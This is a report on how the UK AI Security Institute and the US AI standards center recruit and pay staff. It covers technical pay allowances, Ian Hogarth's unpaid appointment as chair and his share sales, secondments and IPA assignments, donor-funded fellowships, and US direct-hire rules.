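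Managers in technology companies are used to supervising engineers who earn more than they do, but civil service pay normally follows rank. It is hard to tell how much resentment the difference causes. The split salary may help a little, since the institute can point out that engineers receive an ordinary base salary plus a supplement for scarce skills. But it must then justify which jobs count as technical, which is awkward when a policy analyst who has taught herself to run model evaluations earns half as much as an engineer doing similar work.

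The annual limit on pay costs could add to the tension. Allowances under the standard digital framework do not count towards the 3.5% limit, but increases in a department's own allowances normally do. Unless DSIT has a special arrangement, a larger allowance for AI specialists would leave less for everyone else's pay rise.

### The search for new rewards in 2026

In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for an *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* to help improve what it offers staff. The job covers the technical allowance, retention and "non-standard reward approaches", a term the institute did not define. It pays £44,620, less than the smallest Level 6 allowance.

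The institute called this work a top priority for its director and chief technical officer. Its leaders evidently do not believe the mission will be enough to keep staff indefinitely if pay stays the same.

UK departments have limited room to raise pay. For 2026–27 the Cabinet Office has ruled out special cases for performance-based or capability-based pay, although it has invited ideas for later years. A department can still ask for more money to recruit or retain a particular group, but it must prove that low pay is causing severe problems and find savings to cover the cost in the medium term. The deadline for these requests was 31 October 2026.

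Officials can approve a pay case without a minister if it affects fewer than 500 staff and adds less than one percentage point to the 3.5% limit. The institute's technical team is small enough to qualify. For a specialist on £135,000, a 4.5% rise would be worth about £6,100.

A retention payment might be easier to target at people whose two-year terms are ending. DSIT would have to fund a performance-related payment from a bonus fund that is a fixed share of its pay costs, while any other retention payment would count towards the 3.5%. Giving 100 specialists £10,000 each would cost £1 million a year, before tax and other employment costs.

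The institute could also add a pay level above £145,000. The senior pay rules would let it pay up to £174,000 without the Chief Secretary's approval, as long as DSIT could fit the increase within its annual limit. The extra £29,000 would mean little to a researcher with a $2 million offer, but it could be enough to hire one who needs £160,000.

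## An outside chair with direct access to ministers

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak's government made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chair of the taskforce that later became the UK institute. Hogarth had founded the concert-listings company Songkick and the investment firm Plural, and since 2018 he had co-written an annual report on progress in AI. He never became a civil servant, so the ten civil service exceptions did not apply to him. He took no pay and did the job alongside his work at Plural.

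Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the science and technology secretary, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's *first progress report* (2023). The taskforce's spending, however, went through DSIT's ordinary accounts and was subject to the usual Treasury controls. DSIT's permanent secretary, its most senior official, was the Accounting Officer, so she answered to Parliament for how the department spent public funds.

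### Chair, director, adviser and advisory board

A chair of this kind sets the organisation's direction, represents it in public and speaks for it to ministers. The director, who runs the organisation, was Ollie Ilott in 2023, a civil servant who came from Downing Street.

An adviser gives a minister opinions but does not lead an organisation. Matt Clifford, another technology investor, later advised the prime minister on AI for one day a week, according to *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, a written answer to Parliament (Murray, 2025). The taskforce had an advisory board, whose first seven members included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, Paul Christiano, who formerly ran language model alignment at OpenAI, and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

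A chair who can telephone the prime minister does not have to wait for a meeting. The government had found its earlier AI advisory boards slow, and had let one of them, the AI Council, lapse. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, explained why at a hearing in November 2023 (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said the council's members had given valuable advice, but it met quarterly, so officials were always preparing for the next meeting or responding to the last one.

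### Appointment by a minister's choice

DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024) describes Hogarth as a "ministerial direct appointee". Ministers can choose such an appointee without advertising the role or ranking candidates. The appointee becomes a public office holder, has no employment contract and is normally unpaid.

No independent regulator checks the choice. Direct ministerial appointments fall outside the remit of both the Civil Service Commission and the Commissioner for Public Appointments, who oversees many posts on public bodies. Ministers regularly consult the Commissioner on their decisions about the posts the Commissioner oversees, according to *Appointments without competition* (2026), published by the Commissioner's office.

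In July 2023, a month after Hogarth started, the government promised annual lists of direct appointees, but the Institute for Government, a think tank, later found that departments had produced none. The government first published guidance on these appointments on 30 October 2025, according to *Ministers*, another written answer (Thomas-Symonds, 2025).

The UK government's *Updated desk note* (2024), an internal document that replaced one from June 2022, was in force when ministers renewed Hogarth's appointment in December 2024. Under it, officials had to advise the minister in writing on why a direct appointment was better than alternatives such as an open competition, and on whether they could manage any conflicts of interest. The minister had to consult Downing Street before committing to anyone. Terms would usually be shorter than 18 months and could be extended by up to 18 more.

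The note describes these posts as short-term and advisory, such as leading a review or championing a cause. Building a research organisation does not fit that description easily. The UK government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026) now tells officials to consider the risks of any duties that might look "executive or quasi-executive", and tells ministers not to make direct appointments merely because they are quick.

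Both versions forbid ministers to delegate executive authority to a direct appointee and require a senior civil servant to hold the budget. These rules are hard to reconcile with the UK government's June 2023 announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, which promised "delegated authority" so that the chair and taskforce could make decisions quickly. The 2022 rules may have been looser, but more likely any formal authority went to the taskforce's officials, and Hogarth influenced how they used it.

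### What Hogarth brought, and what needed Ilott

Hogarth could approach leading researchers who already knew him or had read his work. In September 2023 he told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the taskforce had recruited ten people with frontier AI expertise in 11 weeks, although companies were offering such people ten times as much to stay (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). A capable official without his reputation would probably have had fewer calls returned.

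It is hard to say how many of the ten came because of Hogarth, because Sunak's summit was also drawing attention to the taskforce. Hogarth also deserves little credit for the AI companies' promise of access to their models, which the government was already reporting on the day it announced his appointment.

Hogarth's other advantage was that he could get decisions quickly. If another department refused to let its specialists help the taskforce, a director would normally take the disagreement up through several layers of officials on both sides. Hogarth could raise it with the prime minister, who could settle it for both departments in an afternoon.

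The clearest published example of help from the prime minister is Ilott's recruitment. Ilott had led the prime minister's domestic private office, and Hogarth publicly thanked Sunak for releasing him. Before that, Ilott had headed COVID strategy at the Cabinet Office during the pandemic's first year and managed officials working on the Brexit negotiations. Hogarth said he himself was still learning to speak "civil service".

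The taskforce needed both an outside chair and a strong director to recruit people. If Hogarth persuaded a researcher to leave her company, officials still had to find a hiring exception that fitted her, get her salary approved and start any security vetting. Without a strong director, an outside chair could easily have promised jobs faster than DSIT could issue contracts.

Ilott's background also makes it harder to judge the value of Hogarth's direct access. Ilott had become director straight from the prime minister's private office, so he knew whom to call there and might have settled many disputes without a chair.

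### The Vaccine Taskforce as a precedent

The government said it had modelled the AI taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Boris Johnson appointed Kate Bingham, a biotechnology venture capitalist, to chair that body in May 2020. Like Hogarth, she was unpaid, reported to the prime minister and had not gone through an open competition. In December 2020 Britain became the first country to give people the Pfizer vaccine outside clinical trials, and Bingham left around then.

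Bingham's success is good evidence that an outsider with industry knowledge and a prime minister's backing can get a government to move quickly. It is weaker evidence about how to test AI. Her team had to choose and buy products, while a separate medicines regulator decided whether they were safe. Hogarth's team had to examine AI companies' products itself, so his ties to those companies mattered more. Its work also had no natural end, whereas Bingham could leave once the vaccines were arriving.

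The courts have considered other pandemic appointments made without open competition. In 2020 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, chose Baroness Harding as interim chair of the National Institute for Health Protection and Mike Coupe, a former supermarket chief executive, as director of testing at NHS Test and Trace. The Runnymede Trust, a race equality charity, and the Good Law Project, a campaign group, challenged the government's approach.

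In February 2022 the High Court declared that Hancock had breached the public sector equality duty in deciding how to make those two appointments. The duty requires public bodies to properly consider discrimination and equality of opportunity when they make decisions. The judges rejected the rest of the challenge and did not say that ministers must always hold an open competition.

A minister may therefore still pick a chair directly, but must first consider whom that method might exclude. The 2024 note recommended looking for several suitable candidates from a broad range of backgrounds. The government's announcement of Hogarth's appointment described his qualifications but did not mention any other candidates. Baroness Harding told him "I have been in your shoes" when she and other Lords questioned him that September.

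### The conflict agreement

Hogarth had invested in several companies that the taskforce might test or buy from. He told the Lords that he and Sarah Munby, the permanent secretary, went through every investment he had made. He owned shares in Stability AI when he became chair. Ben Brooks, the company's head of public policy, sat on the same panel of witnesses as Hogarth and welcomed his appointment.

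Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, suggested that DSIT publish the measures it had agreed, and Hogarth welcomed the idea. Munby (2023) replied in October that the signed statement was commercially sensitive and should stay private. DSIT published Hogarth's declared interests a year later, 16 months after he started. The terms below come from DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, as updated in February 2025.

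| Company | Business | Directly within the taskforce's scope? | What Hogarth did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Frontier AI models | Yes | Sold his shares |
| Conjecture | AI safety research | Yes | Sold his shares |
| Lakera | Security for AI systems | Yes | Sold his shares |
| Stability AI | Image and language models | Yes | Arranged to receive no personal financial gain from his shares |
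| Faculty | AI services for organisations | No | Sold his investment anyway |

The sale price was the value of the shares in June 2023, when Hogarth became chair, so any later increase went to the buyers. The agreement does not identify the buyers or explain why he kept the Stability AI shares. Perhaps nobody would buy them at the June 2023 price.

Hogarth also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share non-public information from his role with his outside interests.

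He continued to work as a general partner at Plural. He agreed to take no part in its decisions to buy or sell holdings in companies directly within the institute's scope, and to give up any direct economic interest in those companies, except where he was a minority, passive investor in a collective fund. His other declared roles included chairing Phasecraft, a quantum software company, and several directorships. His wife ran a carbon-removal start-up. DSIT judged that his remaining financial interests did not relate to the institute's work.

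### What the agreement removes and what it leaves

The sales deal well with the most obvious problem, because Hogarth could no longer profit from Anthropic shares if the institute gave the company's models a favourable report or delayed a damaging one.

The choice may have cost Hogarth a great deal of money. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023. Ignoring dilution from new shares, a stake worth $100,000 at the lower valuation would be worth $22.5 million at the higher one. Hogarth called the choice "expensive" and pointed out that he has a mortgage. Few candidates could afford to do the same and work unpaid, so any government that copies the arrangement would have fewer people to choose from.

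Under the exception for collective funds, Hogarth could still benefit indirectly from a company that the institute tests. Plural could also invest in businesses just outside the institute's scope. If unpublished tests showed that AI models were becoming much better at hacking, for example, a partner in an investment firm might look more favourably on cybersecurity start-ups. He could do so without telling anyone what he had learned, or even noticing the connection.

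A larger gap in the published recusal terms is that, inside the institute, they cover only procurement. They do not require Hogarth to stand aside when colleagues decide which company's model to test first or how strongly to word a finding. This matters less for Anthropic once he has sold his shares in it. But he backed the company early, and selling the shares would not end any friendships he has there or change his view of which developers are trustworthy.

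In evidence to the Lords, he credited leading AI companies with "earnest" efforts to test their own models, but said it was untenable to rely on companies that mark their own homework. The institute has since found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's. This is mildly reassuring, but the institute keeps much of its research private, so outsiders cannot compare how it treats different companies.

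The same relationships helped make Hogarth useful as a recruiter, so the government could not have removed them all without losing part of what it wanted from him. It could have extended his recusal to testing decisions and published the terms in 2023 without making him less persuasive to researchers. Recusal may not always be enough, and the chair of the Commons science committee raised that question in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) after Clifford accepted a role at Anthropic.

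### Is Hogarth still chair?

DSIT listed Hogarth's first term as the 18 months from 12 June 2023 to 11 December 2024, and his renewed term as ending on 9 December 2025. Nine days after that, Murray included him in an answer among the appointments that had ended, and gave his commitment in 2025 as ten days a year. By then the institute had far too many staff for anyone to lead in ten days a year, so he can hardly have been doing the job he did before the 2023 summit.

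According to the official record, his term ended in December, but The New York Times called him the institute's chair in May 2026, in an article for which it interviewed him. Ministers may have reappointed him, or the newspaper may have used an old title. If ministers did extend his term, the usual three-year limit for a direct appointment would have run out in June 2026, and anything longer would have needed special justification. The Cabinet Office's September announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), did not name a chair.

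The government returned to this model in July 2026, when it set up a separate AI Taskforce to promote the use of AI, again citing the Vaccine Taskforce. Its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Vallance is much less of an outsider than Hogarth was, because he has served as chief scientific adviser and as a minister.

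The same announcement moved responsibility for the institute from DSIT to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which may reduce the institute's need for a well-connected chair. In November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister themselves, in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

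## Staff borrowed from universities, charities and companies

A researcher on secondment keeps her job and expects to go back to it. That makes her easier to recruit, but it also gives her a reason to care what her usual employer thinks of her work for the government. She can't reduce this conflict of interest by selling shares, as Ian Hogarth could with his.

### What counts as a secondment

A person on secondment works temporarily for another organisation, but her usual employer (the lender) keeps her as an employee and takes her back at the end. Either organisation may pay her, or they may split the cost. Several other arrangements can look much the same to colleagues, so identifying a secondment requires knowing who employs her, who pays her and where she will work afterwards.

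| Arrangement | Who employs her | Who pays | Where she goes afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secondment | The lender | Lender, government or both | Back to the lender |
| Joint appointment | Both organisations, part-time | Each pays its share | She may keep both jobs indefinitely |
| Unpaid leave | The government, while her old employer keeps a post open | The government | Back to her old employer |
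| Fellowship | The host or a sponsor | Often a donor | Usually a new job |
| Consultancy | Usually herself or her own firm | The government, through a fee | Her next client |

Unpaid leave is the easiest of these to confuse with secondment, since a professor returns to the same university job after either one. A university can usually end a secondment early, but it cannot simply call back a professor on unpaid leave, because she has her own contract with the government.

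### The UK institute's known secondees

In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce announced that Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang would join it on secondment to help develop "social evaluations" of frontier models. They had co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways of governing powerful new technology. The taskforce did not say who would pay them or how long they would stay.

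Founders are unusual secondees because they have no boss at their home organisation, though they still have to keep it running. These founders' organisation was also one of the taskforce's official partners.

Yarin Gal kept his Oxford post while working for the taskforce, which did not call his arrangement a secondment. It is probably better described as a joint appointment, though the paperwork may say otherwise. The arrangement also suited a longer job, and in spring 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) still listed him as one of its three research directors.

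Two other early recruits had different arrangements. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, worked with the taskforce while it planned its research before the summit, which sounds closer to consultancy. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the PhD student who was already at DSIT when Hogarth arrived, was a government employee. The taskforce also used outside experts who stayed with their employers. Heidy Khlaaf, for example, led its joint work with Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company.

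The government has not published a total for the institute's secondees. It has clearly named only the two founders, who both came from the same nonprofit. The Civil Service Commission's 2025 list of well-paid recruits includes no secondees to the institute, but it could easily miss a postdoctoral researcher on loan from a university.

The list shows that DSIT, the institute's parent department, borrowed a digital specialist for six months through a programme that brings in private-sector staff. The competition regulator borrowed 12 lawyers, for five to eight months each, from law firms whose clients may well have cases before it. The institute could have tried borrowing engineers from AI companies, which have a similar interest in its work, but the known records include no such loan.

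A two-year appointment may have suited the testing body better than a secondment. An engineer who has left her old employer can work on any company's model, and that employer can't recall her halfway through a test.

### Who can lend staff to a US agency

American agencies borrow people mainly under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970. The U.S. Code lets the head of an agency arrange an assignment if the lender and the employee agree and the work will benefit both organisations. An assignment can last up to two years and be extended by up to two more.

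The lender can be a state, local or tribal government, an accredited American university or a federally funded research centre. The eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, the official online text of the regulations, also allows nonprofits to lend staff, but only if one of their principal functions is to provide research, advice, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. An agency certifies each nonprofit after seeing its founding documents and proof of its tax status.

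An ordinary company fails that test because it exists to make a profit. Congress wrote the Act to move skills between the federal government, other governments and universities, and added "other organizations" in 1978. Congress was almost certainly not thinking about AI developers, but the rule stops them from lending engineers to the office that tests their models.

The rule also excludes many of the people who know most about those models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) says the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI, are likely to be eligible. It describes OpenAI, which has nonprofit and for-profit parts, as a less certain case, and says eligibility could depend on which part employs the person.

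US agencies cannot borrow company staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), but they can appoint them as experts or consultants. These appointees may not do the work of regular employees, which makes it hard to use them as testers in an office whose regular employees test AI models. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that Congress could extend the IPA to companies that employ AI security specialists, with safeguards against undue influence.

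The employee must also have worked for the lender for at least 90 days in a career position. Student research assistants don't qualify, so an American in Rajkumar's position could not have come from his university on an IPA assignment. After four continuous years on loan, an employee must return to the lender for at least 12 months before another agency can borrow them.

### Detail, appointment and cost

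An assignment takes one of two legal forms. On detail, the researcher remains the lender's employee for most purposes. The agency can instead give her a temporary appointment, which makes her a federal employee while it lasts. An appointment looks more like leave than a secondment, but under either form the assignment ends automatically if her employment with the lender ends.

OPM's guidance for agencies, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, lets a borrowed researcher lead a project, assign work and set deadlines, so she could run a test of a new model at the US center. She cannot appraise or discipline federal staff, so someone else would have to do that for those helping her.

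The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost. OPM advises that whichever organisation benefits more should pay more. In guidance from about 2004, the NIH, the federal medical research agency, told its managers to work out a "benefit ratio" and generally split the cost according to it.

Suppose a university spends $225,000 a year on a researcher, $180,000 in salary and $45,000 in benefits, and details her to the US center for two years. The two sides agree that the center will get 80% of the value of the assignment and the university 20%, because she will return knowing how the government tests models. They split her salary and benefits in the same proportions, so the center reimburses the university $180,000 a year ($360,000 in total) and the university bears $45,000 a year ($90,000 in total). The university must also find someone to teach her classes.

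If the university can't afford its share, the center can agree to pay more. Alternatively, a foundation could give the university the $90,000. If it gave the full $450,000, the center would pay nothing for her.

Borrowing a junior researcher can add a non-negotiable cost. If the center detailed someone earning $80,000 to an established job with a minimum federal salary of $120,600, it would have to pay the $40,600 difference. It could avoid this by giving her a set of duties specific to the project instead, in which case she would stay on her university salary.

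### Which ethics rules bind a borrowed researcher

A borrowed researcher must obey most of the ethics laws that apply to federal employees, even if her university pays her entire salary. She may not disclose confidential information or work on a matter in which she or her usual employer has a financial interest. An analyst on loan from METR, for example, could not help the center decide whether to give METR a contract. After her loan ends, she also faces the U.S. Code's restrictions on former federal employees.

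The U.S. Code's *Salary of Government officials and employees payable only by United States* forbids anyone outside the federal government, except state and local treasuries, to pay a federal employee's salary for government work. The ban covers people on detail, whose salaries usually come from outside the government. However, the IPA probably authorises the lender's payments, since it expressly allows details without reimbursement.

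That would not permit a donor to pay the researcher directly. The Department of Justice found no implied exception to the ban for White House Fellows, who work in government for a limited time, because Congress had exempted only those short-term employees who serve no more than 130 days in a year. This helps explain why foundations that support IPA assignments give their money to the lending organisation.

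The rules deal mainly with money. The METR analyst would have to stay out of the contract decision, but she could still prefer METR's way of testing models because she helped develop it, though she might be right to prefer it.

### Who came to the US center on loan

The clearest case is Adam Russell, who helped set up the center on an IPA assignment as its chief vision officer, according to *Adam Russell*, his biography at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. The University of Maryland had earlier lent him to help launch a federal health research agency, and he is now on loan to the National Science Foundation.

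Rob Reich, a political scientist, joined as a senior adviser on "public service leave" from Stanford, according to the Department of Commerce's 2024 announcement of the center's new leaders. The department did not say who paid him. He may have come on an Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) appointment, which can look like ordinary leave from the university's side, but the announcement doesn't confirm this.

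The center had seven announced leaders by April 2024, and it is even less clear how the other five joined. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, had founded a nonprofit that might have been able to lend him, but the announcement does not say whether it did. Mara Campbell and Mark Latonero came from other parts of the federal government.

The center has also been open to guest researchers, who work at NIST under an agreement without joining its payroll. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* listed guest arrangements as one way to get involved, alongside federal hiring and collaborations with nonprofits, but it did not name any guest researchers.

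These routes matter more when the center isn't recruiting. The September 2026 version of NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, none of which were hiring. One team, which studies how people use AI systems in practice, still took part in a research associateship programme run through the National Academies.

### National experts in Brussels

The European Commission borrows staff mainly from the governments of EU countries. Under its general rules, these staff, called seconded national experts, stay on their home employer's payroll while the Commission normally pays them a living allowance. A secondment can initially last up to two years, and the total is usually no more than four.

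The AI Office is part of the Commission and can borrow experts under the same rules, but it is unclear how many it has borrowed. These secondments are attractive because an official from a national AI regulator would already know some of the companies in her country and would take home what she learned in Brussels.

An official on loan from a national government would have an outside loyalty to that government rather than to a company, although the interests of the two can coincide. A French official might know that her government wants Mistral AI, a French developer, to do well against its American rivals.

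### An official lent back to her old department

Laura Gilbert created and directed the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools for the public sector. In 2025 she left the civil service, then returned on secondment to DSIT, which was taking over her team. *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* (Shone, 2026) reported that the institute, the former prime minister's think tank and consultancy, had hired her and immediately lent her back to the government to do her old job.

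Gilbert gave a different account to openDemocracy (2026), which published the article. She said she was on loan from the Ellison Institute of Technology, founded by Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle, and that she went back briefly to hand over to an interim replacement. OpenUK's *Dr Laura Gilbert*, a biography, also lists the Ellison Institute as her employer, with one day a week on secondment to the Tony Blair Institute and another to DSIT. After four months she left the department to become the Tony Blair Institute's head of AI.

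This was a secondment on either account, because an outside organisation employed her while she worked for the department. Governments normally borrow people for knowledge their own staff lack, but DSIT was borrowing back someone whose knowledge the government had only just lost. If Gilbert's account is right, she later moved to a different organisation from the one that had lent her.

Gilbert's old team presumably gained from an orderly handover, and openDemocracy did not report any decision in which she favoured either institute. But her new employer also gained a staff member working inside a department it might want to influence, which openDemocracy called a potential loophole in the rules that stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues. The simplest alternative would have been to finish the handover before she resigned, if her new employer could wait.

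Tom Westgarth's secondment was more conventional but may have given an outside organisation more influence over policy. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, paid for him to spend 11 months in DSIT from November 2024. By his own account on LinkedIn, he advised the government on delivering its AI Opportunities Action Plan. The secondment put one of the institute's own people in the team carrying out a policy it cared about.

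The Tony Blair Institute replied that Westgarth had announced the secondment at the time. That is a good response to a charge of secrecy, but it doesn't settle the question of influence. A spokesperson said the government made "no apologies" for bringing in outside expertise and that the usual propriety and ethics rules applied to all secondees.

Gilbert and Westgarth worked on government software and AI policy rather than model testing. Their cases are evidence of what DSIT would accept, but they do not show how the UK institute chose its staff.

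### Fellows paid by donors

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American nonprofit, recruits people with technical knowledge and places them in government offices and think tanks. Horizon pays their salaries and benefits, while the host office supervises their work, according to Opportunity Desk (2025). Past fellows have worked at the Department of Commerce, the US center's parent department. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes only one Commerce placement, at the bureau that runs export controls, so it does not show that the center used Horizon fellows.

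The Washington Examiner reported that the IPA allows Horizon to pay fellows in government. If so, this use of the IPA fits poorly with OPM's instructions to agencies not to use it to help people change careers and not to offer assignees permanent jobs. Horizon's fellows have no previous post at Horizon to return to, and many receive job offers from their host offices or from elsewhere in government. Horizon is open about wanting fellows to move into government careers. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026) presents the fellowship as the start of a career in public service.

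Most of the criticism concerns Horizon's funders. Horizon received its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker backed by Meta co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and another $11.8 million in 2023 from a second Moskovitz organisation. Moskovitz has identified with effective altruism. Many members of that movement fear that AI could cause a catastrophe and support limits on selling advanced chips to China. At least two Horizon fellows worked on such limits during their placements.

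Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest and described it as the AI industry placing its staff in Congress. The second claim seems overstated, because the main funders named were philanthropic and export controls restrict what chip companies can sell. But donors with strong beliefs can influence policy as much as donors with a financial stake.

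Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, does not select fellows for their ideology and leaves the host to direct their work. It had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and some fellows have published criticism of the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

This is a fairly strong defence against the claim that donors direct the fellows, but a weaker one against the claim that donors influence which experts the government gets. If a donor will pay for a specialist in AI-designed pathogens and nobody will pay for one in discrimination by algorithms, an agency short of money will probably end up knowing more about pathogens, even if every fellow is scrupulously independent.

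Meta gave the Alan Turing Institute $1 million for fellows who would spend 12 months in the UK government's Incubator for AI, according to Horton (2025) in *Meta funds $1 million search for AI talent to boost UK government*. DSIT gave details of the new fellows' work in January 2026. They would build open-source tools for public services, according to Dunton (2026) in *DSIT collaborates with Meta and Anthropic to modernise government services*.

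Meta has released many AI models that anyone can download, so it could benefit if the government got used to building on open software. The public could also benefit, because open tools are cheaper to share and easier to inspect. Meta paying for fellows who build software seems much less troubling than Meta paying for the people who decide whether its next model is dangerous.

### Is borrowing fast, cheap and reversible?

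Defenders of all these arrangements usually argue that a government can get an expert quickly and at little cost, and can send her back if the placement doesn't work out.

Speed is the weakest argument for borrowing staff, at least in the US. An IPA assignment takes three to six months on average from first paperwork to start date, and sometimes a year, according to Partnership for Public Service figures cited by the Institute for Law & AI. That does not look faster than ordinary federal hiring, which averages 101 days, although the two figures measure slightly different things. A loan from an organisation that another agency has already certified should take less time. In Britain, the taskforce announced its two secondees within 11 weeks of Hogarth's arrival, but it was hiring other people just as fast.

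Borrowing staff can be cheap for the government, mainly because the host needs no budget for their salaries. In 2026 Binghamton University listed Horizon salaries of $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, close to what the US center could pay its own engineers.

An outside organisation pays these staff, however, and the public does not always learn how much it pays or what work they do. During the 2024 election campaign, the AI company Faculty lent a member of staff to Peter Kyle, then in opposition, for one day a week over two months. Labour declared this as a donation worth £36,000. That October, when Kyle was running DSIT, Faculty lent the department someone for four months. The government declined to tell openDemocracy what that person did.

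A better argument is that an agency that discovers a conflict can end an IPA assignment at any time, which is far easier than dismissing an employee. But the lender can end it too, and the Institute for Law & AI warns that a university or research group might refuse to release its experts in an AI crisis.

Sending someone back also doesn't remove what she has learned. If an engineer from one AI company spent six months testing a competitor's unreleased model, confidentiality rules could forbid her to describe it to her old colleagues, but she could still remember which approach had worked when planning her next experiment. A university biologist who spends six months writing test questions about pathogens poses much less of a problem, even if she returns early.

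## Direct hire and limited-term appointments in the US

An engineer at an AI company cannot join the US center on loan, so she has to become a federal employee. The center can appoint her through direct-hire authority, which lets an agency choose any qualified applicant without ranking candidates or applying veterans' preference. The agency must still advertise the job publicly.

### What counts as a severe shortage

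Congress created the current form of direct hire in the Homeland Security Act of 2002. An agency can use it for jobs with either a "severe shortage of candidates" or a critical hiring need. A shortage means too few suitable people exist or they will not take the job. A critical need arises when an event, such as a new law, a presidential order or a natural disaster, forces an agency to hire urgently.

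OPM, the federal personnel agency, normally decides whether either condition exists. OPM's *Direct Hire Authority* requires an agency claiming a shortage to name the jobs, grades and locations and supply documents, generally from the past year. The agency might show that few qualified people applied for earlier vacancies, that many turned down offers, or that recruitment bonuses did not help.

NIST did not have to show a shortage of AI specialists in particular. According to NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System (APMS)* (2012), OPM agreed as early as 1987 that all of NIST's scientific and engineering jobs at pay band III and above were in short supply. NIST began piloting the current form of direct hire in January 2011, then gave the Department of Commerce a justification for the shortage finding and an analysis of the effect on veterans. After consulting OPM, the department made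 the authority permanent in 2012.

The permanent authority originally left out three occupations, including IT management, the category in which the center now advertises for AI engineers. NIST added all three in April 2019, in a notice also titled *Alternative Personnel Management System (APMS)* (2019). When the center was set up, the permission to hire directly for these occupations was already more than four years old.

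The shortage finding is also very broad. In 2026 NIST relied on it to advertise for a social scientist to manage the center's partnerships with AI companies. People who can negotiate a testing agreement with a leading AI company may well be scarce, but NIST did not need to distinguish them from social scientists in general, who are not obviously scarce.

### From a two-page resume to a job

NIST has published a guide to its hiring paths. The table compares its ordinary public competition with direct hire.

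| Step | Ordinary public competition | Direct hire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public advert | Required | Required |
| Check of minimum qualifications | Required | Required |
| Rating and ranking of applicants | Yes | No |
| Veterans' preference | Yes | No |
| Priority for displaced federal staff | Yes | Yes |

In 2026 CAISI used direct hire to seek a member of technical staff for its Frontier Assessment team, which tests American and foreign models.

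Applicants submit a resume of up to two pages through USAJOBS, the federal jobs website. Reviewers ignore anything beyond the second page. Applicants may also answer four unscored essay questions. If they do, they must certify that they wrote the answers themselves, without help from a consultant or a language model.

NIST's human resources office then checks whether the applicant is eligible and qualified. For the lower of the two pay bands, she needs a year of fairly senior experience that includes AI research or building software systems. The higher band requires experience of leading technical teams and projects. Only experience counts, paid or unpaid, so a doctorate cannot qualify her for this job.

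She must also show attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. A strong researcher is probably most likely to fail here. If she fills her two pages with publications and gives no evidence of customer service, the human resources office could mark her "not qualified" before anyone on the Frontier Assessment team sees her name. She could ask the office to reconsider, but that would take time.

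The office refers every qualified applicant to the selecting official without ranking them by merit. If 100 people apply and 40 qualify, the official receives all 40 names.

Federal employees who have lost their jobs, or are about to, can still claim priority over other candidates if the hiring office scores them at 85 or higher. The office may therefore have to score a displaced employee even though it ranks nobody else. NIST cautions that this priority does not guarantee an interview or a job.

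After the official selects her, she must pass a drug test and a check that she is suitable for federal employment. She must also file a confidential report on her finances within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards. Unless the center asks earlier, it might therefore not learn that she owns shares in an AI company until after she has started work.

The center can make more than one appointment from the same advert, and NIST may pass applications to managers with similar vacancies. This could save more time than skipping the ranking of applicants, since a second team would not need to advertise.

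### Does the best candidate get the job?

OPM has told agencies to pick qualified people in roughly the order they applied. It reasons that an agency with a true shortage of candidates should take qualified ones as it finds them, and that the rule keeps veterans from being passed over. This would be an odd way to staff a center that depends on a few excellent researchers, because an outstanding scientist could lose to an adequate one who applied earlier.

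Agencies do not seem to follow OPM's instruction closely. The Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent federal agency that studies the civil service, surveyed agencies for *Direct-Hire Authority Under 5 U.S.C. § 3304* (2021). Of the 19 that replied, 17 used structured interviews for direct-hire jobs and 15 said direct hire helped them hire the most qualified candidates. The board could not find the instruction in the law, the regulations or the main hiring handbook. OPM had put it in approval letters and a 2018 memo.

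CAISI's advert did not include the instruction either. The center's managers can probably interview the qualified applicants and choose the one they prefer. This would preserve much of the competition but leave less of a record of why they chose that applicant.

Direct hire is less open to favouritism than a British exception because the job is advertised publicly and strangers can apply. However, a manager who already had someone in mind could advertise, wait for that person to qualify and select her. Some personnel staff told the board that colleagues saw direct hire as less fair than ordinary competition, and a couple said managers could use it to get around veterans' preference.

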